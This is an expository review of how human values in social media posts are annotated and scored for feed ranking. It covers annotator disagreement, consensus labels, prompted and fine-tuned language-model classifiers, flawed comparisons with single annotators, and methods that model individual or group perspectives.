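Ambiguity in the text is hard to isolate as a cause of disagreement. It often comes from missing context, and Fleisig and colleagues note that labelling tasks often give annotators very little. Annotators in the X study saw replies together with the posts they answered, which removes some of the problem. Homayounirad and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the text matters. They trained a language model to predict, from an argument alone, whether the four annotators would disagree about a value. It scored 0.80 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms,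 against 0.51 for guessing. Random slips would not be predictable from the text. But annotators can disagree because an argument is vague, the categories overlap or their outlooks differ, and the prediction doesn't separate these causes. The researchers also counted a case as subjective even if only one of the four annotators differed, and they acknowledge that this mixes subjectivity with noise.

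### Disagreements that a rule could settle

Some disagreements that at first look like differences of outlook come from unclear categories. Epstein and colleagues give two examples from their raters' comments. One post warned that a huge solar storm was about to reach Earth. One rater saw caring or universal concern in it because the author was giving people useful information. Another thought of the northern lights and human smallness, and saw humility and a love of nature. In the other post, a football player drafted into the NFL thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought the post was about caring and dependability, while another thought it was about the player's success.

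In the solar storm case, both raters understood the post but differed over whether to label the act of sharing the news or the event itself. One sentence in a codebook could settle that. The football case is harder because the story contains both gratitude and success, and a rater has to decide which matters more.

A similar gap concerns posts that attack a value, because raters without a rule for them will each choose their own. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, told annotators that a sentence which violates a value still expresses it, and had them record separately whether the sentence was for or against the value. The instructions for GPT-4o's rough screening of the X posts also counted a post as reflecting a value if it opposed that value. Under either rule, the earlier example of a post mocking people for helping their neighbours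 could score high for caring, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' ranking scores would give it 0.

Rating a post for caring also requires deciding who counts as close. In a pilot study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers selected the combinations of post and value that best captured differences among the raters. One was a politician's announcement of a law giving health care to Korean American veterans of the Vietnam War, rated for caring, which the survey defined as devotion to the welfare of one's in-group. The rating depends partly on whether the veterans belong to the politician's in-group, which is a matter of interpreting the definition as well as the post.

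Such problems remain even when separate teams follow the same guidelines. In the nine-language collection, each language had its own team. The Hebrew team found a value in 86% of sentences, while the French and English teams each found one in 30%. The Hebrew texts may have been somewhat richer in values, but Yeste and Rosso attribute part of the gap to the teams' habits, and warn that comparisons between languages mix differences in the texts with differences in labeling. A classifier trained on the Hebrew labels would find values in most sentences.

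### Do people see their own values in posts?

If raters disagree because their outlooks differ, their ratings should be related to other things about them. Epstein and colleagues tested this by comparing people's ratings with the values they held themselves. How strongly people held a value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post for eight of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 19, so eight is good evidence that people's own values affect what they notice.

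However, it doesn't explain the largest disagreements. Caring, dependability and humility had the largest errors, but none of them is among the eight, and neither is any other value in the self-transcendence group.

Republicans were also more likely than others to see hedonism, stimulation, self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, humility and preservation of nature in a post. The researchers suggest that this may follow cultural and political divides. The survey's branching structure could also explain part of it. Hedonism, stimulation and the two self-direction values make up the whole openness-to-change group, so if Republicans were more willing to say yes to one question about that group, the rates for all four could rise. Age made almost no difference.

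Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, draw on content analysis to distinguish two kinds of hidden meaning. One lies in a pattern of cues, such as a remark that marks the previous sentence as sarcasm, and readers can be trained to spot it. The other is "projective", meaning that readers have to use their own ideas to judge it. Annotators can identify partisan name-calling largely from cues. Humility in a post about a solar storm is closer to projective meaning, so more training in spotting cues may not help much.

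Raters can also differ in outlook without being biased. Fleisig and colleagues point out that someone whose rating is far from the average may belong to a community that the post is about, and so know more than the other raters. They also note that demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. In work on hate speech, people's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content helped to predict their labels, while gender and education did not. A panel balanced by party and age, like the one in the X study, can therefore still lack the outlooks that matter for a particular value.

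### What longer training changes

The raters in the X study had a few minutes of practice, but the annotators who labelled Jigsaw's set of 11,973 news comments had much more. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues interviewed candidates, asked them to think aloud while labelling, and then hired eight part-time annotators, in two groups of four, for 17 hours a week over ten weeks. Each group had three training sessions of an hour and a half, in which the annotators labelled examples alone and discussed where they differed, followed by two and a half hours of solo practice. After that, a researcher met each group every week to go over hard cases.

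Agreement was much higher than in an earlier set of about the same size, which crowd workers had labelled from a template without any discussion:

| Attribute | Alpha, crowd workers | Alpha, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The average gain was 0.25. The raters, their training and their supervision all differed, so the comparison can't show whether the discussions caused the gain. The annotators thought the discussions were responsible, and several said that hearing how colleagues read a comment had changed their own approach. They were also still finding new problems with the definitions weeks into the work, and a one-hour survey would never reveal those problems.

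The pay per rating was about the same as in the X study. Annotators had to label at least 30 comments an hour for $15, and one group later labelled at least 40 for $18, so each comment cost at most 50 or 45 cents. The extra expense came from training hours, weekly meetings and a skilled researcher's time. It seems modest for a dataset that will train a classifier used on millions of posts.

The higher agreement may not mean the labels are better. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues note that alpha measures how well annotators match one another and doesn't reflect the quality of their labels. Of the seven annotators who answered a survey about themselves, one placed themselves left of centre and none in the centre or on the right. One said it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics. A small group with similar views will agree more easily, and may agree on a reading that other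 people would reject. Annotators may also lack the knowledge to understand a comment. One struggled with comments that assumed familiarity with Canadian politics or Catholic teaching, and annotators who all misunderstood a comment in the same way could agree on a wrong label.

In *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media*, Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023) had three experts and 304 crowd workers label 5,035 posts, and the two groups agreed only moderately. They also warn that much of what people post consists of stock phrases rather than sincere statements of value. An expert may dismiss a holiday greeting as a stock phrase when an ordinary reader would label it as expressing tradition.

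Epstein and colleagues take the low agreement in their data, which persisted after training and gating, as a sign that value expression often has no single right answer. This goes further than their data allow, because the training was brief and the gate was easy. Jigsaw's results suggest that discussion and better definitions would have resolved some of the disagreement. But training also changes what a label records, from what an ordinary reader sees in a post to how a group has decided to apply a definition. Labels from trained raters are therefore better for testing whether a classifier follows a codebook, but worse for predicting whether someone who asks for more caring content will recognise it in the feed, since that person has never discussed with a trainer whether the definition covers neighbours.

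## Training a classifier that gives each post one score

A ranking formula needs one number for each post and value, even when annotators disagree. To get it, researchers usually combine each post's ratings into a consensus label and set some of the labelled posts aside. They then build a model and compare its scores with the labels on the posts they set aside.

### One label from several ratings

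Suppose six annotators rate post A, about the hospital lifts, for caring and give it 6, 5, 5, 4, 0 and 0. The mean is 3.3, which rounds to 3. A majority vote on whether the post expresses any caring gives "present", by four to two.

Epstein et al. and Kolluri et al. both use the rounded mean. A post that all six annotators rated 3 would get the same label as post A, although nobody gave post A a 3. A model trained only on these labels can't learn to distinguish a post that everyone finds mildly caring from one that readers disagree about. A vote also discards the strength of the ratings, since six 1s and six 6s are both labeled "present".

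The model has to be tested on posts it wasn't trained on, because it could do well on familiar posts from memory. Epstein and colleagues set aside 1,496 of their 5,211 posts for testing. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, worked with single sentences from English news articles and party manifestos. They kept all the sentences from a document together when they split the data, so that having seen part of a document in training couldn't help a model on the test.

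### Training and prompting

Yeste and Rosso trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 44,758 labelled sentences. DeBERTa is an encoder, which turns a text into numbers that a classifier can use. The model outputs one probability for each of the 19 values, and supervised training adjusted it to bring those probabilities closer to the labels. The researchers counted a value as present if its probability exceeded 0.18.

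Prompting doesn't change the model, and human labels are used only to test its answers. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) combined prompting with training. They had GPT-4 label 20,000 posts from the Russian network VKontakte for ten Schwartz values, then trained an encoder on its answers. The encoder was cheap enough to run on 1.1 million posts.

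| Study | Model that scores the posts | Use of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted with 19 definitions and two coded examples | Testing |
| Kolluri and colleagues (Alexandria) | GPT-4o-mini, prompted with definitions | Testing |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o, with further training on 600 consensus labels | Training and testing |
| Yeste and Rosso | DeBERTa, compared with three prompted models | Training and testing |
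| Milkova and Rudnev | Encoder trained on GPT-4's labels | Checking GPT-4 and the encoder |

Prompting makes it easy to add categories because it doesn't require labelled examples. This let Alexandria offer 78 values, although only 12 were tested. Training does require labelled examples, but a trained model can learn rules that nobody wrote down, along with the annotators' bad habits. For example, if annotators regularly count neighbours as people one cares about, a trained model can learn this from their labels, while a prompted model has to guess it from the definition.

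Yeste and Rosso compared the two approaches on the same test sentences. For each value, they calculated F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that match the labels) and recall (the share of labelled cases that the model finds). They averaged F1 over the 19 values, so rare values counted as much as common ones. The best trained encoder scored 0.314 and the best prompted model 0.241. Both scores are low, and no system reached 0.18 for humility, self-directed thoughts or interpersonal conformity.

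The winning encoder had 184 million parameters and the largest prompted model had 123 billion, so training on labels made up for a large difference in size. But the encoder had an advantage, because its training and test sentences came from the same collection and were labelled by the same annotators. The prompted models got no examples, and all three date from 2024 or early 2025. Yeste and Rosso call the prompted scores a floor. Their result is good evidence that labels help a model reproduce those annotators' judgements, but it doesn't show that the encoder would do better on posts from X.

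*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) reports a similar gap between a trained classifier (0.29) and a prompted one (0.24). The prompted classifier assigned 1.07 values per sentence on average, while the annotators in Yeste and Rosso's data assigned 0.58 and found no value in about half of the sentences.

GPT-4 also assigned too many values to the Russian posts. Milkova and Rudnev ran it five times on each post and compared its majority answer with that of three experts. Its average recall was 0.89, but its average precision was only 0.44. For universalism, it found every post the experts had marked, but fewer than one in five of its positive answers matched theirs. Counting a value only when at least four of the five runs agreed raised precision to 0.53 and lowered recall to 0.80.

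The five GPT-4 runs agreed with each other much more than the experts did, with a kappa of 0.65 against 0.30. This shows only that GPT-4 is consistent, since it can make the same mistake in all five runs. The experts' low agreement may have come partly from having to judge one value at a time. Three new experts who could assign several values to a post reached a kappa of 0.60, but GPT-4's F1 against their majority labels was still only 0.53.

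Milkova and Rudnev turned the five answers into soft labels, which keep some of the uncertainty. A label was 1 if at least four runs found the value, 0.6 if three did, and 0 otherwise. The encoder they trained on these labels scored an F1 of 0.71 on 4,000 new posts. GPT-4 had labelled those posts too, so this score measures how well the encoder copies GPT-4, including its mistakes.

Better prompts can reduce the problem. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) found that different language models interpret values differently, and that repeatedly revising a prompt after studying its errors brought the labels closer to those of experts. Researchers who do this need fresh expert labels for the final test, because they have fitted the prompt to the old ones.

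### Training on the posts that raters agree about

In Epstein and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's ratings without further training had an average rank correlation of 0.165 with those of individual raters, compared with 0.201 between two people rating the same post. To improve the model, the researchers drew 1,000 random posts with more than six ratings each and kept the 600 whose raters agreed most. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further for this task) on the rounded mean ratings of those posts.

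On the held-out posts, the fine-tuned model's correlation with individual raters was 0.294, compared with 0.260 between a rater and the consensus of the others. The model did about as well as the consensus of eight or more people. Labeling the 1,000 posts cost at least $3,500 at 50 cents per rating, which is little for a gain of this size.

Part of the gain may come from learning how raters usually rate each value. On average, they rate humility much higher than personal security. A model that ranked the 19 values by average rating and gave every post that same ranking would probably correlate positively with most raters' ratings. Epstein and colleagues don't report how well such a fixed ranking would do, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.165 to 0.294 reflects a better reading of individual posts.

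Training only on agreed posts makes sense because, with seven or eight raters, the mean rating of a contested post is unreliable and may not reflect anyone's view. But this leaves out 400 of the 1,000 posts, including those that divide readers most. The training set therefore contains few posts like the one about the football player and his teacher. The fine-tuned model still gives such a post a single score, with no sign that readers disagree.

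The selection probably also leaves out many posts that express almost no values. Raters who agree that a post expresses almost none can still have a rank correlation around zero, so they appear to disagree. Such posts are common in ordinary feeds, and a model needs examples of them to learn when to predict 0 for every value.

The test posts weren't selected this way, so the 0.294 includes performance on contested posts. But Epstein and colleagues don't report a model trained on 600 random posts, which would show whether choosing posts that people agreed on helped. They also adjust the scores to individual readers, as described in the next section.

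### Do the models beat a human annotator?

All three teams that worked with posts from X compared their models with a single human annotator. The measure is the mean absolute error, or distance from the consensus, where the annotator's own rating doesn't count towards the consensus:

| Model | Scale | Model's MAE | Single annotator's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o (Jahanbakhsh and colleagues) | 0 to 6 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
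| Fine-tuned GPT-4o (Epstein and colleagues) | 0 to 6 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini (Kolluri and colleagues) | 0 to 2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that their model does at least as well as human annotators for all but three values. They list the exceptions as stimulation, hedonism and achievement, but their results table shows personal security instead of hedonism. Kolluri and colleagues make the same claim for all but two of the 12 values they tested, restraint and diversity.

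These comparisons set a low bar, because they put one person's rating, with all its quirks, against an average from which most quirks have cancelled out. Suppose a very large crowd would give post A an average of 4 for caring. Five annotators each miss this true mean by a random amount with a variance of 1, independently of one another. It is easiest to work with squared distances, because the variances of independent errors add up:

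- One person against the mean of the other four: 1 + 1/4 = 1.25
- A model that always gives the true mean, against the mean of all five: 1/5 = 0.2
- A model that is always a whole point too high, against the mean of all five: 1 + 1/5 = 1.2

So a model that is wrong by a full point on every post still beats the human annotator, although the annotators are right on average. More generally, with *k* raters whose errors have variance σ², a model with a constant error *b* wins if

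b² + σ²/k < σ² + σ²/(k − 1)

The more the raters disagree, the larger σ² is and the easier it is for the model's error to fall below the human figure. For humility, one of the most disputed values, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' model differed from the consensus by 1.41 points on average, which was still below the human figure of 1.53.

Random errors shrink when several people rate a post, but a model's systematic errors don't. If the model adds a point of caring to every post, the order of the feed stays the same, but if it adds the point only to posts by politicians, those posts move up for everyone who asks for more caring.

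The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the prompted GPT-4o's accuracy. Its root mean squared error was 1.45, against 1.74 for an annotator, so it is a better guide to the average reader than one annotator is. If each post had six raters with independent errors of equal size, a model that always gave the true mean would still have an error of about 0.65. Under those assumptions, GPT-4o typically missed the true mean by about 1.3 points.

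MAE has another weakness here because most ratings are 0. A model that always output 0 would have an error equal to the average rating. In Epstein and colleagues' published figures, ratings across the 19 values average 0.72 for posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for the value and 1.57 for posts that it had. The overall average would be about 0.8 if GPT-4o flagged one post in ten for a typical value, and 0.93 if it flagged one in four. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues took their test posts from the same collection, so a model that always output 0 would probably have had a lower error than both their model (0.95) and their human annotators (1.07), and come close to the fine-tuned model (0.76). It would still be useless for ranking because it would give every post the same score.

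Alexandria's test has other problems. Five people rated about 30 posts for each of the 12 values, and the model agreed with their rounded average 81.2% of the time on whether the value was present. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for restraint to 100% for biological and physiological needs. Based on the precision and recall that Kolluri and colleagues report for each value, a model that always answered "present" would have been right in about 70% of cases.

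Rounding also favored the model when Kolluri and colleagues compared its errors with the annotators' errors. Suppose four annotators give a post a 1 and the fifth gives it a 2. The mean, 1.2, rounds to 1, so a model that answers 1 has no error. But each annotator was compared with the unrounded average of the other four, so the four who also answered 1 each get an error of 0.25. Epstein and colleagues' comparison has the same flaw.

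The choice of test posts matters more. Because many values are rare, Kolluri and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of posts that their model had scored 0, 1 and 2. This was a sensible way to find positive examples, but it left too few of the posts that the model misses in the test sample. Suppose the model marks 20 of 1,000 posts as expressing a rare value and is right about 17, but overlooks the value in 98 of the other 980. It has found 17 of 115 cases, or 15%. A test sample of 20 marked and 10 unmarked posts would contain about 17 cases that the model found and one that it missed, so the model would appear to find 94%.

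A platform can't pay people to rate every post, so a model can be useful if it predicts the average reader's ratings better than a single annotator does. The stronger evidence that a model can do this comes from the fine-tuned model, which matched a panel of eight or more people on rank correlation. The results for the prompted models don't show that they judge values as well as people do.

### Why GPT-4o looks better on one measure and worse on another

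GPT-4o did better than a single person in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' test and worse in Epstein and colleagues' test, before fine-tuning. One reason is that MAE measures distance while rank correlation measures order. In this invented example, the model is closer to the consensus but gets the order wrong:

| | Caring | Dependability | Tolerance | Other 16 values | MAE | Rank correlation with consensus |
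|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Person | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.08 |

The person identifies the same values as everyone else but gives high scores, which raises the MAE. The model misses both values and adds one that isn't there, but its numerical errors are small.

The tests also differed in what the models had to match. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the average of several people's ratings. Epstein and colleagues' figure of 0.165 is GPT-4o's average correlation with individuals, and no single set of scores can match everyone when people rate differently.

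The prompts may also have mattered. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave the model two worked examples and any images in the post, and told it that a post reflects a value if the post supports that value. Epstein and colleagues publish only one value prompt, which they used for the rough screening of posts. It has no examples and also counts posts that oppose a value. If most raters give such posts a 0, high scores from the model lower its correlation with the raters. Neither team tried both prompts on both measures, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

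### Which values the models mix up

A model that confuses caring with tolerance can have the same average error as one that confuses caring with dominance. Chetvergov and colleagues studied which values models confuse, using 20 runs of different language models on their 1,000 short Russian texts. The models named the most prominent of ten Schwartz values in each text, along with two alternatives. They picked the reference value 68.3% of the time on average, compared with 85.9% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B, and 78.1% for individual human annotators.

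The comparison between people and models is somewhat uneven. The annotators had a guide with definitions, while the models saw only the names of the values. However, the reference labels came from two other language models, which may share labeling tendencies with the tested models.

The errors followed a pattern. Just over half (50.9%) went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, against 24.4% if each model had spread its wrong answers at random while using each label as often as it did. The models mixed up stimulation and hedonism in both directions, while the other three confusions in this table ran mostly one way:

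| Reference value | Model's answer | Share of texts | Share in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

In this ten-value version of the theory, benevolence covers caring and dependability, and universalism covers universal concern, tolerance and preservation of nature. Many models would classify a post demanding free transport to hospital for every patient in the country as kindness to sick people, and fail to detect the demand for equal treatment. A user who turned up caring would then see the post, but one who turned up universal concern might not.

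In about two thirds of its wrong answers, the model listed the reference value as one of its two alternatives. A system that scores every value separately may therefore perform better than these error rates suggest, because the right value can still get a fairly high score. Definitions might also help, since the difference between helping one's own circle and helping everyone is easy to state.

Small confusions can still skew the overall results. In more than half of the errors, the models chose a value from the wrong one of Schwartz's four groups. Overall, their answers overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Milkova and Rudnev found the same bias in GPT-4's labels. Of 314 posts that most experts placed under conservation, GPT-4 placed 31 under openness to change, but it made the opposite error on only 6 of 335. The experts placed posts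 about wanting to be healthy under conservation because they saw a fear of illness in them, whereas GPT-4 seemed to read them as being about fitness or self-improvement.

Both studies used Russian texts, so the drift may be weaker or absent in English. The X data show a possible sign of it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 212,663 posts from users' feeds, and it labelled stimulation and hedonism more often than any other value. Epstein and colleagues' human raters gave their highest average ratings to humility, caring and dependability, and rated stimulation much lower. The two sets of posts differ, and X's ranking may actually favour exciting posts. But anyone who uses a language model to measure which values a feed promotes should first check the model for this bias.

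The pattern also varies widely between models. In Chetvergov and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. A platform that replaced one of these models with another could noticeably change its users' feeds even if it kept the same definitions and value weights.

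## Training classifiers that keep the disagreement

Take the post in which a football player drafted into the NFL thanks his fourth-grade teacher, and suppose that a large crowd judges whether it expresses caring. For 70% of the raters the post is mainly about his success, and each of them marks caring with a probability of 0.2. The other 30% notice the gratitude, and each marks caring with a probability of 0.9. A classifier trained on all the labels together learns the pooled probability:

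0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

This prediction is well calibrated for the whole crowd, since 41% of the labels are positive. But it is 0.21 too high for the larger group and 0.49 too low for the smaller one. It also hides the difference between this post and a vague one that every rater marks with a probability of 0.41.

Taking a majority vote before training makes things worse. If three people from the larger group judge the post, there is a 10% chance that most of them mark caring. If all three come from the smaller group, the chance is 97%. The consensus label therefore depends on who was assigned the post, and the training data will contain similar posts with opposite labels.

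Some researchers build classifiers that model each group, or even each rater, separately. They start from perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators carry information and are not all error. Such a classifier is harder to use in a feed, because the system has to select whose judgement to predict before the viewer has read the post. It can also learn the annotators' mistakes as well as their outlooks.

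### One prediction per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained one model to predict each annotator's label from the text alone. A shared encoder turns the text into numbers, which go to a separate small final layer, called a head, for each annotator. Each head learns from the posts its annotator labelled, while the encoder learns from all the posts. After training, the researchers took a majority vote over the predicted labels, instead of over the annotators' labels before training.

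They tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model's F1 against the annotators' majority label was 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models did worse than both (0.535), because each was trained on only part of the data. The heads added less than two minutes to a training run of about 20 minutes.

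The results for emotions were less clear. The researchers used Reddit posts that 82 people had labelled for six emotions, and the heads beat the majority model on only two. When they kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the heads beat it on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

The spread of the predictions may be more useful than their majority. On the Gab posts, the spread tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence. The variance of the predictions, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could use a large spread as a reason to ask a human about a post, or to leave the post where it is in the feed.

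However, a platform that only wants to find contested posts may not need the heads. Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the heads. On value labels, the direct method was far better. Homayounirad and colleagues tried three ways of predicting each of their four annotators' labels and looked for cases where the predictions differed. These methods spotted disagreement with an F1 between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 from guessing. The same language model reached 0.70 when trained to predict disagreement directly. Part of the gap may arise because one wrong prediction out of four is enough to create a false disagreement or hide a real one. The direct method also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers could balance its data with paraphrased examples.

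A model with one head per annotator needs no input from the viewer when ranking, but it can't predict a new user's judgement because it has no head for that user. Training one would take many labels. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while people in the X study rated 30.

The heads also preserve some kinds of error. Random slips don't depend on the text, so they mostly average out when a head has plenty of data. But if an annotator misunderstands the definition of caring in the same way on every post, the head learns the misunderstanding as readily as it would learn a considered view.

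Davani and colleagues suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one head per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this approach beat both majority voting and individual modelling, with far fewer parts to train. A new user would still have to label some posts before the system could choose a group for them. Grouping by agreement also doesn't remove careless raters, since people who click 0 on everything agree perfectly with one another and could form their own group.

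### A jury that the designer picks

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also predicts each annotator's label, but lets the classifier's designer choose whose predictions count. The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model receives the text, a code for the annotator and facts about that person, such as race, gender and political affiliation. It combines a language model with the kind of network that recommends films, since predicting someone's rating of an unseen comment is much like predicting their rating of an unseen film.

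The designer then decides who should fill twelve seats, for instance six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating of the comment and takes the mean. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median of their means. The median changes little if the model mispredicts a few jurors' ratings, but it can be wrong if the model mispredicts most of them in the same direction.

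In the football example, a jury with the same make-up as the crowd would give the post a score of about 0.41. A jury with six people from each group would give it 0.55, so a cut-off at one half would count the post as caring. With five from the smaller group, the score would be 0.49. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, so designers can see how much the verdict depends on the jury's make-up.

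The model predicted individual ratings with a mean absolute error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. When the researchers removed the annotator codes and kept only background information about each person, the error was 0.81, so most of the gain came from identifying the individual annotator. Some of that gain probably reflects how harshly each person rates, because earlier work on the same data found that adding a constant for each annotator helped a great deal. Adding a constant can change which comments a platform removes for scoring above a cut-off, but it would not change the order of one user's feed.

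The largest improvement was for the people the ordinary classifier served worst. The jury model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. In another study, the researchers asked 18 content moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. These juries were more diverse than the original pool and changed the classification of 14% of comments, though this doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

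A jury needs no information about the viewer at the moment of ranking, because the designer chooses the seats in advance. The method therefore works for new users, but it gives every user the same score, so it doesn't solve the problem in the football example. A score of 0.55 is wrong by 0.35 for both groups, so the designer has only moved some of the error from the smaller group to the larger one. A platform could let each user pick a jury, but the user would have to know which annotators read posts as they do, and the weak results for background facts suggest that race, gender and politics are a poor guide. Averaging twelve jurors reduces the effect of one person's carelessness but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most of the jurors share.

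Later researchers have tried to describe people in ways that also work for people who aren't in the training data. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, note that models tied to individual annotators perform poorly for unseen users. The alternatives they list include models based on raters' backgrounds and models based on "value profiles", which are a language model's summaries of raters' explanations. Epstein's team used a short questionnaire.

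### Twenty-five questions for each user

Epstein and colleagues first needed questions that would separate people who read posts differently. They arranged the ratings from their pilot study in a table with a column for each of the 51 people and a row for each of the 570 combinations of post and value. They subtracted each row's mean, which left only the differences between people.

They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of patterns that account for as much of the variation as possible. One pattern might be that people who see tradition in a Christmas greeting also see rule conformity in a political speech. For each of the 25 strongest patterns, the researchers turned the combination of post and value with the most extreme score into a question. One post, about getting out the nice plates for the holidays, appears twice, and users say how much it reflects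 novelty and, separately, how much it reflects pleasure.

The 25 patterns explained 86% of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds. A table with 51 columns and centred rows has at most 50 such patterns, so the top 25 must explain at least 50% of the variation even if the ratings are random.

Next, the researchers trained one random forest for each value. Each forest predicts the rating from 0 to 6 that a person would give a post, using the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores for the post, which estimate the consensus, and the person's 25 answers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 500, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. A tree for tradition might first test whether GPT-4o gave the post a high score for tradition, and then whether the person saw tradition in the Christmas greeting.

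On posts held out from training, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.334 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.294 for the fine-tuned model and 0.165 for GPT-4o without further training. About three quarters of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from learning the consensus and one quarter from the forests.

Even that quarter may not all come from personalisation. The forests learned from ratings of about 3,000 posts, so they could also have corrected mistakes in GPT-4o's estimate of the consensus. Retraining them without the 25 answers would separate the two effects, but Epstein and colleagues don't report this test.

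They also held out posts rather than raters, so the same raters appear in the training and test data. Because 25 answers on a seven-point scale can nearly identify a rater, the forests may have learned the habits of particular raters, which would not help with someone new. The questionnaire was designed for new users, so the most important test is still missing. It would be easy to run on the existing data by leaving some raters out of training.

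The questions cover only 12 of the 19 values. They leave out humility and dependability, two of the three most disputed, yet personalisation changed the humility scores the most, by 0.77 points on average. The model must be predicting how someone sees humility from their answers about other values. That can work if people's views of the different values are correlated, but a direct question would be safer. The gains were somewhat larger for men and for Republicans.

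To rank posts, the system needs each post's consensus scores and the viewer's 25 answers. The scores take the most work to produce, but they are the same for every viewer. For users who skip the questionnaire, the system can use the consensus scores alone. Epstein and colleagues argue that the method avoids sensitive personal attributes. That is narrowly true of the inputs, but the questions include posts about Jesus, Palestine and a Republican primary, so the answers could reveal a good deal about someone's religion or politics.

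The model learns a user's mistakes along with their views, so a user who hurries through the questions will get a feed based on careless answers. Repeating two of the questions would catch some of these mistakes. A consistent misreading is less of a problem here than in the earlier designs. If a user thinks "caring" includes gratitude and asks for more caring, a feed that follows their reading gives them what they wanted, even if the codebook's definition doesn't include it.

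### Groups based on reasons

Parappan and Henao group annotations instead of people, so the same person can belong to one group on one post and another group on the next. They form the groups in three ways:

- By stated reason. A language model turns each annotator's written reason into numbers, and an algorithm clusters similar reasons. In one dataset, about whether to support an action, an item concerns waking a boyfriend who sleeps too long. An annotation in a group centred on care supports it, and one in a group centred on autonomy opposes it.
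- By Schwartz category. GPT-4o-mini assigned each annotation to one or more of the ten original Schwartz values, and psychologists judged 95% of a sample of 3,000 assignments correct.
- By background, such as age, ethnicity and country.

The model learns an embedding *v*ₖ, a list of numbers, for each group *k*. To predict a label, it adds the group's embedding to the text's embedding and passes the sum through a small network. If an annotation belongs to several groups, the model uses the average of their embeddings. The output is the probability that someone judging from that perspective would give a positive label.

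For labels with two levels, training minimises this loss:

loss = Σ CE(y, p) + λ₁ Σₖ αₖ KL(Pₖ ‖ Qₖ) + λ₂ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖²

The cross-entropy CE compares each label *y* with the predicted probability *p*. If a rater marks the football post as caring, a prediction of 0.41 gives a cross-entropy of 0.89, and a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.11. The last term keeps the embeddings small, so that the model doesn't exaggerate differences between groups. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two extra terms.

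The middle term penalises the gap between each group's actual share of positive labels, Pₖ, and its predicted share, Qₖ. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is 0 when the shares are equal and grows as they move apart. With simple averages, a pooled prediction of 0.41 would add a penalty of 0.10 per label in the larger football group and 0.53 in the smaller one. The weight αₖ is larger for groups whose labels differ most from the overall pattern, which stops the model from fitting an unusual group poorly to fit the rest better. For labels with more than two levels, the first two terms each sum over every cut-off between levels.

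For Qₖ, however, the formula uses approximately the share of predictions in the group that lie above the group's actual rate, rather than a simple average. Suppose 90% of a group's labels are positive and the model predicts 0.91 every time. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, but the formula counts its predicted share as 100%. The penalty is therefore only loosely related to calibration, and the case for using it depends on how the model does in tests.

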